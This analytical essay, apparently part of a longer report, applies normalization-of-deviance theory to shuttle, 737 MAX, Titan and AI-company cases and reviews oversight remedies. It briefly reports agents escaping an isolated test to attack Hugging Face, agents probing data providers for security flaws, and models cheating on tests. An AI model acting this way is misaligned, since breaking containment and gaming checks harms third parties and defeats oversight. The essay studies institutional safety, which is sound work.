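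In a 31 August post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, where its models' break-ins had occurred, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A pause after a public failure is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. NASA grounded the shuttle after Challenger but still came to accept foam strikes. Organizations that normalize small anomalies still react to large ones, and OpenAI's failure was already public when it acted in August. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because it came before the model's release.

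### Since October

OpenAI's measures have lasted through the autumn. Business Today reported at the end of October that the company was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, said that frontier training should have no live internet access and that GPT-6.1 Astra was among the models the company was holding back. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and admits that this slows releases. Training has apparently resumed under the new conditions.

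OpenAI also wants rivals to accept similar limits. On 1 December, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary, it proposed that leading developers prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. It said it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. Anthropic made a similar argument in February, although OpenAI made its own after pausing alone.

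Anthropic went further than its policy required. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving to safety and security work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

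The delay fits neither side of the test. Anthropic became more cautious without any new incident, and did so within weeks of its stock market debut on 19 November, when investors had most reason to want a new model soon. Anthropic's theory may explain the timing. If pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage because rivals continue, the disadvantage is smaller when the main rival is also holding models back, as OpenAI was. Competitive events can therefore make a company stricter, which Barkett and colleagues do not allow for.

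Anthropic's 2023 pledge was also voluntary, but outsiders could at least ask whether the company had met the condition for a pause. Now the decision depends mostly on the judgment of Amodei and his colleagues, and he has written that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy just before its stock market debut. If so, that suggests some of its rules still apply when they are inconvenient.

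Anthropic has kept reporting on its safety goals. In October it retired a goal on finding ways around its own safeguards, which it judged it had met almost three months early (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). The same month it promised a framework by 15 January 2027 on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Pretraining of its next model is also due to start in January, so it could begin before the framework is finished.

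## What the cases share, and whether the pattern holds beyond known disasters

In all five cases that ended in deaths or in an attack, somebody close to the work noticed the problem beforehand. The cases have less in common after that.

| | Challenger, 1986 | Columbia, 2003 | 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Titan, 2023 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Hot gas reaches the O-rings | Foam from the tank hits the orbiter | MCAS depends on one sensor, and a test pilot responds too slowly | A crack in the first hull, a loud bang in the second | Agents share a message board and reach the internet |
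| Standard it broke | The design allowed no gas to reach the rings | The specification prohibited such debris | None, as Boeing read the rules | None recognized for carbon-fiber hulls | The test was supposed to be isolated |
| How it was accepted | Reviews raised the tolerable damage step by step | Managers reclassified it as a repair job | Staff found no violation of a requirement | The chief executive overruled or fired critics | Responders advised that stopping the test was not required |
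| Who warned | Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall | Engineers who wanted images of the wing | A test pilot and several engineers | The heads of marine operations and engineering, and outside specialists | A security tool in June; perhaps the team that saw the agents in May |
| Where the warning stopped | With Thiokol's managers, then Marshall's | With the managers running the flight | Inside Boeing, before the FAA heard | With the chief executive, and in a misdirected e-mail between agencies | With the on-call responders |
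| Who could have halted the activity | Thiokol, or NASA's two upper levels | The program manager before launch; in flight, managers could only have ordered images | Boeing's program managers, or the FAA | The chief executive, or the Coast Guard | OpenAI's leaders, and perhaps the responders |

Only the two shuttle accidents closely match the definition of normalization of deviance, which requires a standard and a series of official decisions to accept departures from it. Boeing had no long run of damaged parts to get used to, and at OceanGate one man made most of the decisions. At OpenAI, less than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents and the attack. The evidence for this widely used idea is narrow, because both matching cases come from one agency, and Diane Vaughan wrote the best-known account of the first and most of the chapter that applied her theory to the second.

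In all five cases, the work went on unless somebody could justify stopping it. Thiokol's engineers had to show that the seal would fail, and Columbia's engineers needed a "requirement" for photographs. After the second MAX crash, the FAA at first said it lacked the data to ground the airplane. When a passenger who had heard the Titan's hull cracking asked Stockton Rush what would make him stop, Rush answered that he was planning more dives. In every case, the decision-makers were also under schedule or budget pressure.

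The warnings stopped at very different levels of management. A direct line to senior managers might have saved Challenger, because Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore never heard the objection. It would not have helped at OceanGate, where the chief executive had read the inspection report and fired the inspector who wrote it.

Barkett and colleagues claim more uniformity than this. They write that in all three of their cases (Challenger, the MAX, and the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island), people raised concerns through appropriate channels and lost through appropriate processes. But their account of Three Mile Island includes no such objector. It describes operators who dealt with minor faults informally and did not report them, so nobody with authority had a concern to overrule. They also write that the mechanisms behind the older accidents appeared singly, while AI companies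 have all of them at once. But Challenger had all of them by itself: a schedule, a run of safe flights, information that lost its force on the way up, and safety reviewers who depended on the engineers they were checking.

### Cases chosen for their endings

Studying only disasters can show how many followed ignored warnings, but not how often ignored warnings lead to disaster. Barkett and colleagues admit that their cases show how such processes work, "not how often they end in failure". They chose the cases for the quality of the records, and organizations that have not failed do not release such records.

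Production pressure, hierarchy and a record of success are ordinary features of large organizations, so finding them in one may not raise its estimated risk of disaster much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the mechanisms are present in nine out of ten organizations that go on to have a disaster, and in seven out of ten that never do. Finding them in a particular company would then multiply its odds of disaster by 9/7, or about 1.3, which would raise a 2% chance to about 2.6%. The case studies don't show whether the true ratio is 1.3 or 13, because nobody has counted the mechanisms in organizations that stayed safe.

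*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 papers, selected from 147 found in four databases, on fields such as health care, aviation, and oil and gas. It excludes papers that discuss only the space shuttles. Its themes are risk normalization, production pressure, culture and a lack of negative consequences. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector examined.

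The search made that result almost inevitable. Sedlar and colleagues looked for papers that used "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", and they excluded papers that did not discuss either. A researcher who studied a refinery and found that nobody there had come to accept risks as normal would have had little reason to use those terms. The reviewers did not rate the quality of the studies because they considered the literature mostly conceptual. They also dropped 20 papers because they could not obtain the full text. Their method is reasonable for finding out how scholars use the concept, but it cannot show how common the process is.

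Sedlar and colleagues also define the concept as gradual desensitization among people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures without bad consequences. This is closer to the popular use of the term than to Vaughan's, so some of the support from other industries is for a different idea with the same name.

Hindsight also makes warnings look more precise than they were. Roger Boisjoly and David Lochridge each identified the part that later failed. But Rodney Rocha and his colleagues worried mostly about Columbia's tiles, not the carbon panels, and Ed Pierson's warning concerned Boeing's factory, not MCAS.

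### Near misses that count as successes

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem because they choose the outcome themselves. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which chance helped avert a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly.

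This result reflects badly on both organizations and the people who judge them afterwards. Lucky managers got the credit due to successful ones, so neither they nor their employers had reason to re-examine what they had done. If raters judge managers by how things turned out, readers of accident reports probably do too.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, described in the *Electronic Companion* to Dillon and Tinsley (2008), participants read data about failures, and one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more readily and felt less at risk. The researchers considered whether these participants had simply learned from the extra evidence, as a statistician would, but concluded that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

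Whether a near miss should reassure people depends on what they are uncertain about. Suppose a fault appears on either 20% or 2% of flights, engineers consider the two rates equally likely, and the fault destroys the vehicle half the time it appears. They should estimate a 5.5% chance of losing the next flight. If that flight shows no fault, their estimate for the following flight should fall to about 5.0%. If the fault appears and the vehicle survives, the estimate should rise to about 9.2%, because the fault probably occurs at the 20% rate.

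Now suppose they know how often the fault appears but not how deadly it is, and think it equally likely to kill in 80% of cases or in 20%. After one survival, they should lower their estimate of the chance that the next appearance kills from 50% to 32%. NASA's managers were closer to this second situation with foam, since they knew that it came off on most flights. They could learn something about ordinary strikes from each safe landing, but much less about a strike by a piece as large as the one that hit Columbia.

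In a later series of experiments, reported in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin gave people scenarios about a household and a Caribbean cruise in the path of a hurricane, and about an oil rig facing a dangerous storm. They found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next hazard and make riskier decisions, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). They also set out to explain when a near miss leads people to act instead. Tinsley has since written that bad leadership is sometimes the reason organizations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also play a part.

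These experiments support one part of Vaughan's account, that surviving a risk reassures people. Participants decided alone about imaginary projects, with no colleagues to persuade, no contractor's signature to obtain and no earlier approvals to cite. So the experiments don't test her main claim, that a group comes to accept a risk over years through paperwork and precedent.

Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Dillon, Tinsley and two co-authors, who counted the anomalies that NASA staff reported on each shuttle mission. The counts fell over time before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The researchers thought that staff had probably stopped reporting familiar problems, not solved them. But the counts would also have fallen if staff had solved the problems, and these flights were again chosen with the two disasters in mind.

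The business professor Peter Madsen examined two decades of NASA's unmanned flights, which were not chosen because of a famous accident. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that near misses were less likely to be reported when NASA's safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when NASA emphasized a project's significance or put safety ahead of other goals. This is probably the best evidence that the pattern exists outside known disasters, but it comes from the same agency as the shuttle cases and provides little information about whether poorly reported near misses led to failures.

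### How much silence is ordinary

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) describes a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of the AI workers who responded said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

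The headline called these safety concerns, but the question was broader. The 82% would include an engineer who did not mention that a chatbot misquotes prices, or one who kept quiet about doubts over a sales claim. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, so doubts of that kind were common. The 82% also includes people who stayed silent only once, though 54% reported doing so more than once.

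The weight these figures deserve depends on whom Movchan counted as an AI worker and how it found them. People with a grievance are often more eager to respond. If workers who had held back were four times as likely to respond as those who had not, a true rate of 53% would produce a result of 82%. A rate of 53% would still mean that a lot of workers had held back, but not that almost all of them had.

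People in any hierarchy normally hold back some criticism. In a JobAssist survey of workers in general, 34% said they had avoided giving negative feedback about AI because their leaders encouraged its use, according to TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*. The two questions differ too much for their figures to be compared directly. To learn whether staff at AI companies are unusually silent, researchers would have to ask the same question at other workplaces, such as hospitals and nuclear plants. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered its survey, which gives it a weakness that Movchan's may also have.

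Some AI workers have also voiced their worries. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report, commissioned by the US government, about safety concerns among staff at leading AI companies. The report's co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". Evidently, some concerns that people don't raise in meetings still reach outsiders, but those outsiders can't stop a test or a launch.

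### A hundred alarms and five dangers

If everyone did speak up, managers would face the opposite problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an organization logs 1,000 anomalies in a year and that five of them are dangerous. Its reviewers catch 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the others. They will raise

0.95 × 5 + 0.10 × 995 = 4.75 + 99.5 ≈ 104 alarms,

and fewer than five of these, about 4.6%, will be real. A manager who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 95% of the time. Since a dangerous fault does not cause an accident every time, that manager might go for years without finding out about the other 5%.

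Reviewers who flagged only 1% of the harmless anomalies would raise about 15 alarms, a third of them real. That is far more manageable, but few organizations can judge anomalies that accurately, and even these reviewers would have a 23% chance of missing at least one of the five dangerous ones.

Some filtering is therefore unavoidable. Barkett and colleagues argue that operators at Three Mile Island could not have kept the plant running if they had treated every fault as a potential crisis. NASA had given more than 700 shuttle parts its most serious rating, and a manager who stopped work for every worry about them would never have launched. Investigators work backward from the one alarm that turned out to be real, and they have little reason to read the hundred others that looked much like it.

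This is the best defense of the managers in these cases, and it has merit, but it does not excuse refusing an easy check. If an alarm has a 4.6% chance of being real, and a check would reliably prevent the accident, the check is worth making whenever its burden is less than 4.6% of the harm. The steps available in these cases did not require anyone to know the outcome. Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to wait for warmer weather, Columbia's engineers wanted a photograph, OceanGate needed only to plot strain against depth with data it already had, and OpenAI could have stopped one test.

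But a manager has to consider all 104 checks. If each one delayed a launch by a day, NASA would have lost more than three months a year, when it wanted to fly 24 times. Managers need some way to tell which warnings justify a delay, and in several of these cases they had one. They could ask whether the organization had any experience of the conditions it was about to enter. Engineers worry about many things, but they can much less often say that the organization has no such experience. The forecast for Challenger was colder than any earlier launch, and the foam that hit Columbia was some 400 times larger than anything in the tests behind the damage formula.

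### Whether AI companies fit the pattern

False alarms are a particular problem for AI companies because their models misbehave so often. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that as early as March 2026, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for security flaws when the normal route failed. OpenAI's staff were used to models that cheat, and on 27 June the responders had to decide whether this was more of the same behavior. On the invented figures above, a habit of assuming so would usually have been right.

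Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from the accident literature now operate in AI companies, but the record supports some of them much better than others.

| Mechanism | Best evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Executives told employees who had warned about monitoring that tests had to go ahead quickly to meet release dates | OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 and held models back |
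| False assurance from prior success | OpenAI cited GPT-2's harmless release as a reason to think its caution had been unnecessary | The companies also cite tests of each new model |
| Structural secrecy | Leaders restarted OpenAI's tests without knowing about the message board | Jan Leike's objections reached the leadership in full |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write and apply their own safety frameworks | There was little independent oversight to erode |

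False assurance may be a worse problem for the AI companies than it was for NASA. The shuttle's 24 flights at least used the same design, whereas a new AI model is usually more capable than the one before. Barkett and colleagues also object that developers treat good benchmark scores as evidence of safety, although models have often passed such tests while behaving in ways the tests were not designed to detect.

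The last mechanism, "erosion", fits the FAA, a real regulator that came to rely on Boeing, but not the governance of AI, which Barkett and colleagues themselves call "embryonic". In that respect an AI company looks more like OceanGate, which operated without outside approval from the start. Their stronger argument is that the companies building the most advanced models also accumulate the expertise needed to evaluate them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models suggest that a well-funded outsider can still find serious misbehavior, at least when the companies give it access.

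They also hope to use former employees' public statements as evidence, and say that several describe standards eroding through releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. They name Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Agreement among independent witnesses would be valuable, but these accounts are not independent, because all three worked at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo and Saunders signed the same open letter. Leike's best-known complaint was about priorities and computing power, which is evidence of production pressure rather than of slipping standards.

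A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as deviance. NASA's engineers could compare a burned O-ring with its design, but Barkett and colleagues concede that with AI systems the difference between a worrying anomaly and normal behavior is often unclear. Lemieux and Abouzeid deal with this by asking, for each incident, whose rule the agent broke. It might be the user's, the developer's, a safety constraint, or a rule of a third party whose systems the agent touched. Even if the developer accepts a departure from a rule, the company affected by it may not.

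Even the companies' written thresholds leave room for dispute. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that several outside safety experts believed the Hugging Face attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the first model it placed in that category was Astra, on 1 September. The agents had acted without human guidance, but they had mainly broken into one company and the threshold concerns many well-protected systems, so the rule could reasonably be read either way. Such ambiguity makes it impossible to tell whether the company has normalized crossing its threshold.

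This objection doesn't apply to every rule. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to reach the internet, and the team that saw them do so in May knew that. Containment rules like this one are the closest equivalent AI companies have to NASA's specification for the joint, and they are probably the best place to look for normalization of deviance.

The other large difference is that the leaders of AI companies often talk about the danger. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA, Boeing or the US nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage, and note that public commentary on safety is part of some developers' commercial identity. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI has said it does not think the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. No shuttle manager said anything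 like that in public. People who believe a risk is grave but proceed because their rivals will proceed anyway have not normalized it. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause fit that description better than they fit normalization.

However, an organization can acknowledge that a catastrophe is possible and still treat each sign of it as routine. NASA's own paperwork listed the loss of the vehicle and its crew as the consequence of a leaking joint, yet the managers who had signed it kept approving flights with eroded O-rings. The public warnings of AI executives are therefore poor evidence of what happens when an on-call engineer sees an odd alert. Barkett and colleagues similarly reply that awareness does not prevent normalization if the structures that produce it stay in place, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

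They also concede that the evidence fits companies learning under difficult conditions as well as it fits drift, and revisions to the companies' safety frameworks have not settled the matter. Lemieux and Abouzeid sort their conclusions into three grades: the record matches what a theory describes, the theory explains the events at least as well as its rivals do, or there is evidence that rules the rivals out. They place organizational deviance, the family of theories that includes Vaughan's, among the three that best match the incidents of 2026. But they claim only that their analysis as a whole is plausible, since it covers only incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. On that evidence, normalization at AI companies remains a hypothesis.

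A few documents could do much to test whether the pattern holds at OpenAI. The responders of 27 June presumably wrote something when they advised against stopping the test. If they wrote that agents do this kind of thing all the time and it has never mattered, that would be normalization in nearly Vaughan's sense. If they wrote that they had no authority to stop a test, or that the release could not wait, the problem was something other than normalization.

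## Ways to get warnings heard, and the evidence that they work

After Columbia was lost, the accident board recommended that NASA transfer control of the shuttle's technical requirements from the people who ran its budget and schedule to an independent engineering authority. The authority would decide on every waiver, receive its funding directly from headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) quote the recommendation in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for engineers at NASA's Goddard center.

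Under such an arrangement, the tank project could not have exempted itself from the ban on debris. One of the investigators said at a hearing, in a transcript held by the Department of Energy, that a more detailed analysis of the foam might have shown NASA that its problem was more serious than it thought. Hal Gehman, the board's chairman, expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 18 months. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, he wanted a process that would work by then without top managers stepping in.

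### A second chain of command at NASA

NASA first gave "technical warrants" to engineers who did not depend on any program for their authority or funding, an idea it took from the Navy's submarine safety program. By 2005 the agency's chief engineer had an independent role in approving shuttle launches, and Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) described him as providing the opposing argument that had been missing from the deliberations over Columbia.

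NASA soon dropped the warrants and moved the authority into its existing engineering departments. Program managers, engineers and safety staff now have separate reporting chains, and the engineering and safety chains have their own funding. If a project manager and the project's lead systems engineer disagree about a requirement, the engineer can appeal through a chain that the manager does not control.

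This is less independent than the board asked for. On Goddard's chart, the engineering and safety lines both pass through the center's director, as the safety line did before Columbia. Hyde and colleagues defend the design as a "healthy tension" that suits how Goddard is organized. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety advisers, still worries about it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the panel wants technical authority to be assured independence from cost and schedule, and that departing staff and uncertain budgets put effective oversight in doubt.

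NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center, which draws on specialists from around the country. NASA (2004) said the center was already providing independent testing, analysis and review. This makes safety reviewers less dependent on the engineers they check than they were before Challenger.

### The formal dissent procedure

NASA defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against the agency's interests and important enough for higher managers to review. Anyone can file one, regardless of seniority. The dissenter notifies an engineering, safety or medical authority, and the two sides jointly define their disagreement. Each then sets out its view of the risks, and a manager decides. An unsatisfied dissenter can appeal level by level, up to the NASA administrator. The rules forbid retribution against dissenters.

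NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* cites the Challenger launch and the refusal to photograph Columbia as reasons for the procedure. The procedure would have given Rodney Rocha an approved way to raise the concerns he wrote in an e-mail but never sent. Technical authorities are also supposed to seek out people who may disagree, which nobody in charge of Columbia's flight did.

NASA's formal dissent procedure is "data-driven", and the agency expects a dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his worry about the cold, and Rocha wanted photographs because he had no data. An engineer who objects only because the risk is unknown could still find it hard to win. The procedure also applies only after someone has made a decision, so an engineer cannot formally dissent from a delay or from a question that managers never take up. Hyde and colleagues use the word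 "churn" for disagreement that continues without a formal dissent, or after one has failed. Calling it that puts useful pressure on people to file, but it could also teach them that continuing to object is a nuisance.

In July 2025, NASA staff and former staff used the procedure's language to protest cuts across the agency. They addressed their letter, hosted on Action Network, to the interim administrator as the last step in the chain of technical authority. According to WTTW's *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025), 131 people signed publicly and 156 anonymously. More than half, then, did not trust the promise of no retribution enough to give their names. Engineers may trust that promise more in a technical dispute than in a political protest during a year of job cuts.

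### Starliner: a sound decision after an unsound one

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to give NASA an alternative to SpaceX's Dragon for taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Ten of its thrusters failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2019, and three failed on another in 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter to staff (*Message from Jared Isaacman*, 2026) that the inquiries into these flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly".

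NASA published a 312-page investigation the same day. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigation found that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that heat could push the thrusters beyond the range for which Boeing had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk for a flight with astronauts without resolving the problem. This sequence is close to the one Vaughan described, and it happened even though NASA by then had technical authorities, an independent engineering center and a dissent procedure.

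One reason is that NASA had bought Starliner under a hands-off contract, which left the agency knowing too little about the capsule to certify it with confidence, and independent engineers can't object to weaknesses they haven't been shown. Schedule pressure was another reason. In the five years before the flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, and witnesses said that its managers were thought to succeed only if Starliner flew.

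Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should return in the capsule.

In August, SpaceNews reported, an official described an informal poll in which some people were ready to say yes, some said no, and others wanted more data. Nobody had filed a formal dissent, because the program's board had not yet made a recommendation to dissent from. At the final review on 24 August, every NASA organization polled favored bringing Starliner back empty, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024). NASA (2024) explained that "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. In 1986, managers had treated the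 lack of agreement among engineers as an obstacle.

The capsule landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, this time in the part that would have carried the crew. That failure left one direction of control with a single working thruster, and losing that one too would have killed anyone aboard.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, whose members had sat in on the reviews, praised them in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It said that technical authorities had had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove danger. The investigators interviewed 66 people, some of whom gave a different account. Some participants felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe. Some saw managers' optimistic presentations as lobbying, and one said that arguing the other side was like "pushing a rock uphill". People described yelling. Meetings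 had no published agenda, so staff went to all of them to avoid missing the one where the decision was made.

Both accounts can be accurate, because the panel saw the formal reviews and the outcome, while the interviewees described the daily meetings that came before. The panel had noticed one unresolved problem. Somebody had waived the requirement for backup thrusters in the crew module, apparently without the data to justify it, and one of that module's thrusters failed on the way home.

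It is hard to say how much credit the reforms deserve for the August decision. The astronauts could wait for a Dragon, and by the time Starliner docked it had met the main test objectives that needed a crew. Caution was embarrassing and inconvenient, but it did not require anyone to cancel a mission. Earlier, when caution meant another delay, the same institutions let the launch go ahead despite the thruster risk.

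NASA did not at first declare a mishap, although the cost was about a hundred times the threshold for its most serious category. Isaacman wrote that concern for the program's reputation had influenced that decision, and that the program at first investigated itself. It is easier to criticize predecessors' decisions, as he did, than one's own, but the investigators had finished in November 2025, before he took office. NASA reclassified the flight as a "Type A" mishap (NASA, 2026). A week after the announcement, it replaced the head of space operations and the manager of the commercial crew program, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*.

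The panel now says that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. In its 2025 report, the panel asks NASA to require timely declaration. This may be the most useful lesson of the episode, because a required declaration that automatically brings in outside investigators means the people with the most reason to avoid an investigation no longer choose whether to have one. NASA's managers had that choice in 2002, when they declined to classify the loss of foam on STS-112 as an anomaly.

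### Artemis II: an objection heard and overruled

In December 2022 the Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with chunks of charred material missing from its heat shield. The shield's coating is supposed to char and wear away gradually. NASA's engineers reproduced the damage on the ground and concluded that gas had built up inside the coating, which was not permeable enough to let it out.

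The shield for the next flight, which would carry four astronauts, was already built and was even less permeable. NASA had made it that way to make it easier for technicians to test its bond to the capsule, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. Replacing it might have taken a year or more, The Space Review reported. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield and change the route through the atmosphere. The new path was steeper and hotter, and it left the capsule less room to steer away from bad weather (Fortune, 2026).

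*After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* quotes Hill, who chaired an independent team that reviewed the investigation, as saying that two people at first felt strongly that the shield was not good enough to fly. The team argued over its report sentence by sentence and eventually agreed unanimously. Hill credited the depth of NASA's testing and the openness of its engineers. Agreement reached this way can come from fatigue or deference too. Hill was also on the safety panel, though he did the review separately.

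Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields, was not persuaded. He said that NASA did not fully understand the cause of the cracking and was "playing Russian roulette", the comparison Richard Feynman had used for the O-rings. Scientific American reported that Camarda wanted an uncrewed flight to test the new path first. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and a member of the review team, told an interviewer that "this is a deviant heat shield" and that NASA would not want to give it to its crew. He still supported flying because he thought NASA had the problem under control.

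In January 2026 Isaacman invited both men to question the agency's experts. According to an account reproduced by Behind the Black, a blog that opposed the flight, he made clear at the start that he had reviewed the data and accepted the decision. The meeting could answer Camarda's objection, but it was unlikely to change the decision. Still, Isaacman heard the objection from Camarda himself, whereas Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore did not hear the engineers' objections firsthand before the Challenger launch in 1986.

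Artemis II launched on 1 April and splashed down safely on 10 April. Ten days later, NASA reported that char loss was "significantly reduced" in both the number and size of the pieces, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*.

The crew's survival is weak evidence about who was right, because a crew facing even a 10% risk of death would survive nine times out of ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NASA's view implied a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew and Camarda's a 1 in 10 chance, and that an observer thought the two views equally likely to be correct. After a safe landing, that observer should still give Camarda's view a 47% chance of being correct (0.9 ÷ 1.899).

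The condition of the shield is much better evidence. NASA predicted from its explanation that the new path would reduce the damage, and the flight could have proved that wrong. But NASA got this evidence only after four people had taken the risk. The uncrewed flight Camarda wanted would have provided it beforehand, though it would have required a long delay and another rocket. The decision has to be judged by what NASA knew in December 2024. It had found a cause, reproduced it and changed the flight to avoid it, none of which it had done for the foam. It also had no flight experience of this shield on this path. Given both facts, the decision was defensible and Camarda's objection was reasonable.

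### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending toward Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for details, then remove the names and publish what they learn. The FAA pays for the system and agrees not to fine a pilot or suspend a license over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. Barkett and colleagues, who recommend a similar system for AI, call the aviation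 system anonymous, but "confidential" is more accurate, and analysts couldn't ask follow-up questions if the reports were anonymous.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected well over a million reports, so people evidently trust it. It is harder to show that the system has prevented crashes, because regulators began requiring ground-proximity alarms at about the same time and flying became safer for many other reasons. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports of a fault can mean either that the fault is spreading or only that more pilots are reporting it. Collecting a warning also does not oblige anyone to act on it. In late 2018 several American pilots used the system to report problems with the 737 MAX, including a captain who thought the manual badly inadequate, but the airplane stayed in service until after the second crash.

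Aviation's reporting system would need some changes to work for AI. A pilot who has made a mistake mostly fears the regulator, so the regulator's promise of leniency is valuable. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear her employer or the rest of the industry, and no regulator can promise that they won't hold a report against her. The system would have to rely more on confidentiality, which is difficult to protect when perhaps five people knew about an incident.

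### Authority to stop

The Columbia investigators' model was SUBSAFE, the submarine safety program that the Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, a program manager can waive a safety requirement only if a separate technical authority agrees, and a third group checks that the work matches the paperwork.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which the SUBSAFE program had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 20 in the next 60 years. But submarines also became better and fewer. If those changes alone had cut the rate to a tenth, the Navy would have expected two losses and would still have had a 14% chance of losing none (e^−2). This impressive record is probably the best evidence for any remedy here, but it does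 not show how much the split in authority contributed.

The authority to stop work helps little if people don't recognize when to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the right to halt a job they thought unsafe. In April 2010 the crew puzzled over an abnormal pressure test, persuaded themselves that it had a harmless explanation and kept working. Eleven of them died in the blowout that followed.

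A rule that stops work by default avoids that problem. Barkett and colleagues propose that an AI company should move a model to each new stage of release only on positive evidence that it is safe, and that the power to halt a release should belong to someone other than the people who can ship it. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes applies the first proposal. Separating the two powers is harder at OpenAI because its president is responsible for both launches and security.

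### What the law offers staff at AI companies

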